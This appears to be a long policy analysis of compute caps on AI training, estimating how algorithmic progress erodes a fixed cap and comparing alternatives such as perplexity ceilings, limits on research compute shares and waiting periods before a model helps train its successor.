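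A cap would make it easier for followers to catch up by copying. Their final runs would be as large as the leader's, so they would need to learn the leader's methods but would not have to match its results with a tenth of the compute. If copying took seven months and methods improved threefold a year, the leader would keep a 1.9-fold advantage. If it took two months, the advantage would be 1.2-fold. However, a per-run cap would leave the tenfold gap in research compute, and the leader could still pay for the people who make discoveries.

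### When OpenAI's largest run stopped growing

OpenAI's training runs provide a partial test. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Mid-range values and the utilisation assumed earlier give about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the estimate for GPT-5.

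Competition helps explain why OpenAI applied its new post-training methods to a smaller model instead of a very large one. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI had little time to respond, and applying the methods to a very large model would have required more experiments and data.

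If a leader's largest run stops growing, rivals should draw level. These are the scores from Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 149.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 150.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 154.6 |
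| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | April 2026 | 148.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 158.6 |

Google passed GPT-5 in three months, and Anthropic matched it to within the margin of error. Z.ai needed eight months, and by then OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5, which scored eight points higher. xAI had trained a model with far more compute than GPT-5 before GPT-5 was released, but nine months later it was still about a point behind.

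So some of the rivals that caught up with OpenAI's model were still behind OpenAI as a company. OpenAI could put its resources elsewhere, and its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It could also return to larger training runs at any time, as Epoch AI expected it to do. A cap on each run would prevent those larger runs but would still let OpenAI put its resources elsewhere.

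The leading developers were already close together before GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Training compute for the best models grew slowly for most of that time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. This fits the prediction that slower growth at the top brings rivals closer together. But reasoning methods were also spreading among the labs in the same period, so slower growth may be only part of the reason.

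### How to recognise real clustering

Under a cap, ten companies might all report training runs of exactly 10^26 FLOP. Checking whether they were equal in capability would require tests that the best models can't max out, since scores with an upper limit converge even when capabilities differ. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. Win rates against people therefore no longer separate chess programs, although the strongest programs still beat weaker ones. The length of task a model can finish, or its failures per million steps, would be more informative.

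The tests should also be ones the developers haven't seen. Epoch AI warns that companies can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely used index, added an office-work test with private questions to make this harder. If a follower matched the leader on public tests but fell well behind on private ones, the developers would be less closely clustered than they appear.

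An average can hide differences between skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months overall, but the gap was six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is the more relevant figure for a government worried about hacking.

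Lags measured in months are harder to interpret under a cap. If effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year and a cap reduced that to threefold, a fourfold gap in effective compute would correspond to about 15 months of progress instead of seven. The followers would seem to be falling behind even though the gap in capability had not changed. Tracking the difference in scores and how often first place changes hands as well would be better. A company that is always half a point ahead may win every contract that goes to the best model, so its rivals would not be its equals commercially.

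Differences inside companies are the hardest to detect. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaïa, METR's capability figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Inspectors would therefore need to test unreleased models as well as public ones. What a company refuses to publish could also be informative, because developers have much less reason to hide methods their rivals already know.

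## Work out how long a fixed cap holds against algorithmic progress

The slower followers in the earlier example need years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and training methods will keep improving while they grow. A model trained at the cap in the third year will be more capable than one trained at the cap on the first day. If governments chose the cap because they feared models more capable than it first allowed, they will want to tighten or replace it, perhaps before the last follower reaches it. How soon that happens depends on a, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year.

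### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about fourfold.

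The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is about sixfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. The paper first estimates how much capability rises with compute among models from the same family, then attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. The first step relies on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and small changes to that step change the final estimate a lot.

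The highest of the well-known estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In it, Aaron Scher estimates that once a model has reached a capability, the training compute needed to reproduce it falls 16- to 60-fold a year. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their training compute over time. The median reduction across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that used his own weights was 57-fold. As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and had taken about a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold reduction over a year.

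Some of the disagreement arises because Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, while Scher's figures include gains from post-training, which has improved quickly since 2023. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower can learn from the leader's models.

The data are also thin. Scher's slopes for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Ho, gives an even less plausible example, a saving in compute of about fivefold over the month between the releases of Grok 4 and GPT-5. At that rate, progress would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. More likely, OpenAI already had better methods than xAI, and the saving reflects a difference between companies rather than progress over time.

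In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the high result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter.

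Scher forecast that within a year, by late September 2026, somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score of 65.9 with about a twentieth of its compute. His 80% interval ran from a half to a two-hundredth. The critic forecast about a thirteenth. Current scores can't be used to check either forecast, because Artificial Analysis has since revised its index.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a controlled experiment, in which efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Over the whole period, newer data raised efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han expected a low number because some techniques help only in large models and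 they did not test synthetic data.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |
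| MIRI | Catching up to a known capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× for Scher's own forecast |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Patel and Han's, for instance, covers only the noise in their own experiment. Ho jokes that his best guess might change from day to day.

### The erosion formula

Suppose a system takes C₀ FLOP to train today. After t years of progress at rate a, the same capability takes C₀ / a^t. The system becomes legal under a cap of K when that amount falls to K, so

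t = ln(C₀ / K) / ln(a)

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a system threefold each year, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP after ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The table lists this time in years for three systems under the same cap.

| Compute needed today (FLOP) | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
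| 10^26 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^27 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Only the ratio of C₀ to K matters, so the first row also applies to a system of 10^27 FLOP under a cap of 10^26.

The fast rates on the right assume that developers have a stronger model to copy. They would have one under MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because larger models that predate the agreement would stay in use. A developer at the ceiling could train on the outputs of a model that used a hundred times as much training compute. Under a cap set at the frontier, no stronger model would exist. Epoch AI's review points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't let a developer go beyond what the largest runs have achieved. The columns for threefold and sixfold progress are therefore a better guide to how fast the best legal model would improve.

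If the 100× follower's compute grows fourfold a year, it needs 3.3 years to reach the cap. Even at those slower rates of algorithmic progress, a run at the cap would by then be worth far more compute than on the first day: almost 40 times as much if progress is threefold a year, and about 380 times as much if it is sixfold. If a government wanted the cap to hold AI at its present level, the cap would have failed long before all four developers reached it.

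Algorithmic progress also weakens a fixed cap before it becomes law. MIRI expects one or two years to pass before its agreement takes effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would by then allow what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the drafters chose the limit. If they improve 16-fold a year, the equivalent after two years would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the leader's largest run in the four-developer example.

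### Stronger developers at the cap, more developers below it

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of capability, and the performance effect is that each developer gets more capability from the compute it already has.

They illustrate this with a capability X and developers with different budgets. The biggest spender reaches X first. As methods improve, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too. By then the biggest spender can train a model with capabilities well beyond X, so the capability has spread but the leader is still ahead.

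Under a cap, developers at the limit can't use more compute, so the performance effect becomes their main way to advance. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 10^26 FLOP run two years from now would match a 9 × 10^26 FLOP run today. The access effect matters most to developers far below the limit. Even if the follower with 100× less compute never used more than 10^24 FLOP, it could match the leader's present model after 4.2 years. At the 16-fold annual rate for catching up, which is probably more relevant here, it would need 1.7 years.

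If these two developers' methods improve at the same rate, the leader stays a hundred times ahead in effective compute. But a government worried about one dangerous ability will care more about how many developers have it than about the size of the lead.

Suppose the ability appears at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Without a cap, a leader whose compute grows fourfold a year and whose methods improve threefold a year would reach it in about 11 months. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it would take about 25 months. Any follower that had also reached the cap by then would trail only because its methods were less advanced, and the leader might be the only developer with the ability for a few months.

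### Does a cap slow the progress that erodes it?

Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the cap. To find out, Barnett studied 36 pre-training improvements. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train the models in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under caps of different sizes.

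A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out a similar share. Several of the innovations that needed almost no FLOP are more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, so developers can check that they work without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

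The caps in his test are also much stricter than the proposals described earlier. They would limit all the computing a research team does in a given period, whereas most proposals limit a single training run. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP altogether, and those behind FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one of the Transformer's main steps, took about 6 × 10^20. Even a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would easily have allowed both.

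Barnett's counts leave out failed attempts and later large-scale tests, but they also don't account for how researchers might adapt. With little compute, they would probably stop bad experiments sooner and look for ideas that take less compute to test. If the compute used to develop new methods keeps growing at the rate Barnett found, by 2028 the median innovation among those that need a meaningful amount of compute would take 10^24 FLOP to develop, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Limits at that level might then slow research, although a team could spread 10^24 FLOP over many experiments that each stayed under a per-run cap.

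*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a better reason to expect a slowdown. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch to early Transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

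They estimate that known improvements made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. All the scale-independent changes they included improved efficiency by a combined factor of only 2.6.

If the paper is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was developers applying two discoveries in ever larger training runs. A cap would stop the runs from growing, so those gains would stop growing too. The paper warns that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If only the factor of 2.6 over 11 years remained, algorithmic progress would take more than 50 years to erode the cap a hundredfold. That rate is surely too slow to plan around, because it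 leaves out better data and post-training.

The results for LSTMs also have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, as the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for the same kind of effect in data on real models and found it negligible. Neither result is decisive, since the data on real models may be too noisy to show the effect.

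Researchers may also have found methods that favour large runs because large runs were what their employers were planning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility after setting out an extreme case in which scale limits everything. In the symbols used earlier, where C is training compute, A is the quality of the methods and E is effective compute, the usual assumption and the extreme case are

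E = A × C

E = min(A, C) × C

Under the first formula, E can keep rising forever despite a cap on C. Under the second, which assumes A and C are in comparable units, better methods stop helping once A exceeds C, so a cap on compute eventually stops progress. But if researchers respond to a cap by looking for methods that work well at the permitted size, the past pattern is weak evidence of what they would find. They would have a strong incentive to look, because every large company would be stuck at the same limit.

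Recent evidence suggests that algorithmic progress would keep eroding a cap. Epoch AI reports in its review that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, roughly the situation a capped industry would face, and attributes the improvement more to better data than to scale. Threefold to tenfold a year therefore seems a sensible range for algorithmic progress in the first few years of a cap. Progress might slow later if companies used up the easy gains in data and post-training, but a government would be unwise to count on that.

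### Lowering the cap

To keep effective compute constant, a regulator has to divide the cap by a every year:

K(t) = K(0) / a^t

The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows how long the limit on effective compute would take to double if the cap stayed fixed.

| Yearly progress (a) | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time if the cap stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
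| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.6 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 3.0 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 2.0 months |

A schedule written into the law would spare governments a fight over every reduction, and developers could plan for it. A falling cap would also bring followers to the limit sooner, because the limit comes down to meet them. If a follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, the catch-up time becomes

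t = ln(cap / R) / ln(g × a)

With fourfold annual growth and threefold annual progress, the 100× follower reaches a falling cap in 1.9 years, compared with 3.3 years for a fixed one. It also pays less for a run at the falling cap, which at the rental price used earlier would cost $205 million at the start and about $23 million after two years.

The drawback is that someone has to choose a, the assumed annual rate of progress, in advance. If the schedule assumes tenfold progress but the true rate is threefold, the cap after two years is 10^24 FLOP, which better methods make equivalent to only 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods. If the leader may keep its old model of 10^26 FLOP, new entrants can legally train only to about an eleventh of that level, and the gap widens each year. Too steep a schedule would therefore preserve the old ranking. If the schedule instead assumes threefold progress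 and the true rate is tenfold, the limit on effective compute rises more than threefold a year, and the cap fails to hold AI at its original level.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated when the relationship between compute and performance is changing so fast. She would instead set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index.

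Hooker's threshold is meant to identify models that deserve extra scrutiny, and it would need changes to work as a cap. It is set at a high percentile of the year's training compute, so if every large developer trained at exactly 10^26 FLOP, it would stay at 10^26 even as the models improved. Her performance measures would reflect the improvement, so the cap would have to rely mostly on them.

A technical body could instead review the cap regularly, and MIRI's agreement allows for updates to its thresholds. Yearly reviews may be too slow. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, the limit on effective compute would rise sixfold between reviews, and the reviewers would need time to agree on a new figure.

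Such a body could at least measure *a* better than outsiders can. It could ask developers to train small models of a fixed size every few months with their latest methods, then compare the scores on private tests. Developers would have some reason to hold back their best methods, since good results would lead to a lower cap. Tests on small models would miss any technique that helps only near the cap, so the reviewers would need some full-sized runs too.

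### Restricting research

MIRI would try to prevent *a* from rising. Under its agreement, developers running monitored training could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. MIRI calls this a whitelist, and inspectors would flag any newer algorithm as a violation of the research restrictions.

MIRI admits that its thresholds rest on two gambles. One is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The other is that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough, since runs below that size would escape monitoring. A commenter on MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, and argues that governments should make plans that don't depend on enforcing a limit that low.

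The whitelist could shrink the leader's advantage or preserve it, depending on whether the list is public. Inspectors can't check a method against a list unless they know what the method is, so the leader would have to disclose its secret methods to them or stop using those methods. If the list were public, followers could adopt everything on it and narrow the gap in methods. If inspectors kept each company's list confidential, the leader would keep its advantage, and followers could not legally overcome it by inventing new methods.

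In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also describes how those restrictions might fail. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, but some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that won't let foreigners into its military data centres may not let them into a classified research programme either. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, which helps enforcement because a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

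*AI 2040: Plan A* would instead make research public while steering companies toward improvements that don't spread easily, such as large libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This would make it harder for a secret project to benefit from published work, but also harder for honest followers to catch up. Publication should still help those followers with ideas that are easy to copy.

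### When dangerous training fits on a small cluster

A regulator can keep lowering a cap only while it can detect the runs it has banned. *The Closing Window* says a training threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that governments can monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions harder to meet. Lowering the threshold restores the second for a while, but governments still can't enforce it against runs small enough to hide.

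MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, such a cluster could carry out about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A single consumer graphics card could manage about 2.5 × 10^21 if we assume it has a fifth of an H100's speed. The table shows how many years of algorithmic progress it would take before each could train a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today, with the training itself taking one more year.

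| Hardware | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One consumer card | 9.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Scale-dependent progress could make the time in the second row too short, because a method that works well in large runs may do much less in small ones. This scale dependence offers less protection against the 16-chip cluster, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated their 3,360-fold gain at about 10^22 FLOP, which such a cluster could reach within a few weeks.

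Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous system would need, so the real times could be longer or shorter. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once such a system could be trained on a single consumer card. Before that, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or limit their memory. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic of distributed training, in which several small clusters train one model. Each step would make monitoring more intrusive.

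Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make researchers forget a method. A finished model is nearly as hard to withdraw. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and there is no reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett also warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, and so wants them to start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now.

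## Compare a compute ceiling with limits on other quantities

A compute cap evens out the size of developers' training runs but not their other differences. In 2026, AI companies and researchers proposed limits on other quantities, such as how well a model predicts text, how a company divides its chips, and how soon a new model may help build the next one. An older proposal would let a compute ceiling rise a little every year. Each rule would close only some of the gaps between developers.

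To compare these limits, suppose the leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and the follower with a tenth of that. The follower's methods are six months behind the leader's. Its training compute grows threefold a year, and its methods become three times as efficient each year. The leader then starts with a tenfold advantage in compute and a 1.7-fold advantage in methods, or 17-fold in effective compute. Under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, the follower reaches the limit after 2.1 years, but the gap in methods remains.

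### A ceiling on how well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, relies partly on perplexity. A developer's first long training run produces a base model, which predicts the next token in a text. To measure its perplexity, the developer runs it on text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If there are N tokens and p_i is the probability for token i, then

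L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, the kind of loss that scaling laws predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI published approximate log-perplexities for its models since GPT-3.5. The table adds the corresponding perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

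| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI connects with that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki says he can't predict |

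Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit. He wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Business Standard reported that he didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect.

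The main advantage of such a limit is that algorithmic progress doesn't weaken it. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, it reaches the ceiling with a third of the compute and then has to stop. This has the same effect as lowering a compute cap every year to match algorithmic progress, but nobody has to forecast that progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

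If the ceiling is at the level of the leader's present base model, the follower must close the 17-fold gap in effective compute. Its effective compute grows ninefold a year, so this takes ln(17) / ln(9), or about 1.3 years. The follower reaches this ceiling sooner than it would reach the compute cap because improvements in its methods also help close the gap.

The follower's base model then predicts text as well as the leader's, but it costs more to train because the follower's methods are weaker. At the rental price used earlier, training a model at the ceiling would by then cost the leader about $49 million and the follower about $85 million. Both are far below the $205 million for a run at the fixed compute cap, so more developers could afford to reach the ceiling.

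Comparing companies is harder than in this example because they use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would remove the difference.

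Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models directly when they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to publish the result. Suleyman called this a special case and said other labs would need different test data and probably a score per byte.

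OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A ceiling on scores would give companies a reason to look worse than they are, whereas on ordinary benchmarks they want to look better. A company could leave most code out of its training data, score badly on a test made of code, and keep improving its model at everything else. Inspectors would therefore need several kinds of private test text.

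Inspectors would also need to measure loss very precisely. OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss on its data can go, and near that floor, a small improvement in loss can correspond to a large gain in ability. In the scaling law from the meek-models paper, where the floor is 1.7, reaching a loss of 1.79 takes about twice as much effective compute as reaching 1.80. Reaching 1.74 takes about four times as much as reaching 1.75. If inspectors could measure loss only to the nearest hundredth, developers that looked equal could still differ widely.

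The biggest weakness is that perplexity measures only the base model. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, almost three years older, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. (The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts.)

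A leader that reached a perplexity ceiling could put its spare chips into post-training, as it could under a compute cap that counts only the first long training run. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but if those evaluations had to measure all the gains from reasoning, the limit would depend largely on them, which would bring back the usual problems with benchmarks.

Whether a developer could cross a threshold alone is also unsettled. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* that progress beyond each threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. If each company could qualify separately, the one with the best safety team might cross first and pull ahead, whereas companies that all had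 to wait for the same scientific milestone would stay level. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the essay leaves out who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

A limit on risk wouldn't make developers equal either. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments might eventually require each company to keep its estimated existential risk below, say, 1% a month, with outside assessors making the estimates. A company with a stronger safety case could then build more capable models than its rivals, which may be a good incentive.

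### A limit on the share of compute spent on research

Lifland and colleagues would start with simpler rules about how American companies divide their computing power. One option is to require them to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for private research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety portion. Auditors could then check that the work was published, without judging whether each experiment was really about safety.

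In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, two members of the same group, published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They consider a 15% cap on the share of compute that a company may use for capabilities research. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise extremely fast.) They doubt that a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

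A crude calculation supports the size of their estimate. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Reducing that to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut, equal to about a year of growth at the historical rate of fourfold a year. The 64% is illustrative, and a company that already used more of its compute to serve customers would face a smaller cut.

A share limit covers much that a limit on individual runs misses. Larsen and Dean count any computing that improves capabilities, including experiments, data generation and the company's own use of AI models for research. The leader couldn't get around the limit by training dozens of models at the permitted size, because they would all count toward the same 15%.

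However, it would leave the ratio of the two developers' research compute unchanged, as would the 80/20 split that Kokotajlo suggested. A leader with ten times as many chips as the follower would still have ten times as much research compute.

The rule could even widen the gap. A young company with few customers might devote 90% of its chips to research. A leader devoting 64% would start with about 7 times as many research chips, and the 15% cap would increase that to 10 times as many.

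The August version could be harsher on such a company. Suppose its customers need only 30% of its chips. For customers to account for 70% of the compute it uses, the company would have to leave more than half its chips idle or find other customers. If it left them idle, it would have 13% of its chips for all research, while a leader with enough customers would have 30% of its own. The leader's advantage in research compute would become 23 to 1.

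Exempting smaller companies would have the opposite effect. If only the leader had to obey the 15% cap and the follower continued at 64%, the leader's research compute would fall from 10 times the follower's to about 2.3 times. Regulators would then have to decide how large a follower could grow before the cap applied, and the follower might stop growing just short of that size.

Enforcement depends on companies keeping honest records. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, each company would log everything its chips did, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The longer web version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), argues that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports using the permitted 15% of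 its compute for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

If only American companies followed the rule, Chinese developers would gain on them. If Chinese labs divided their chips in the same way as the example company, a 4.3-fold cut would reduce the top American labs' advantage in research compute from 16:1 to a little under 4:1. By the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute advantage into time, that would shrink the American lead from 13 months to about six, before counting distillation.

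Like ChinaTalk, Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too. But a cut this deep would leave much less room for error than ChinaTalk's example of losing half of all compute.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. The proposed limit is a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

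A waiting period limits how quickly each model can help build the next. If the wait is w days, such a chain can add at most 365 / w models a year, and fewer once training time is included. The table also estimates the most progress a company could lose from each wait. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the newest model provided all of that help, a company would lose half of its normal progress while it waited. The real loss would be smaller, because older models could still help.

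| Wait | Most models in the chain per year | Most progress lost per wait | Leader's remaining head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 7 days | 46 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 30 days | None |
| 90 days | 4 | 45 days | None |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 4.5 months | None |

The last column concerns access to the newest model. Suppose the leader normally uses each new model internally for r days before releasing it. If everyone has to wait w days after training before using it for research, the leader's head start over outside users is

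head start = r − w, or zero if w is larger than r

With r = 60, a 14-day wait removes about a quarter of the head start, and a 60-day wait removes all of it. The wait would help a follower only if the leader let rivals use its models for their own research. A leader could also restore its head start by delaying the release. It would be especially tempted to under the nine-month rule, because without a delay it could be selling a model for months before using it in its own research.

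Apart from that head start, a delay keeps developers in roughly the same order. Suppose the follower is seven months behind and both companies must wait nine months. Each company's newest permitted research model is then nine months old, but the follower's is only as capable as the leader's model from 16 months ago, so the follower is still seven months behind.

A long delay could still keep the gap in capability from growing, because it would limit how much AI-assisted research speeds up progress. If such research doubled everyone's rate of progress, a seven-month lead would represent twice as large a difference in capability as before.

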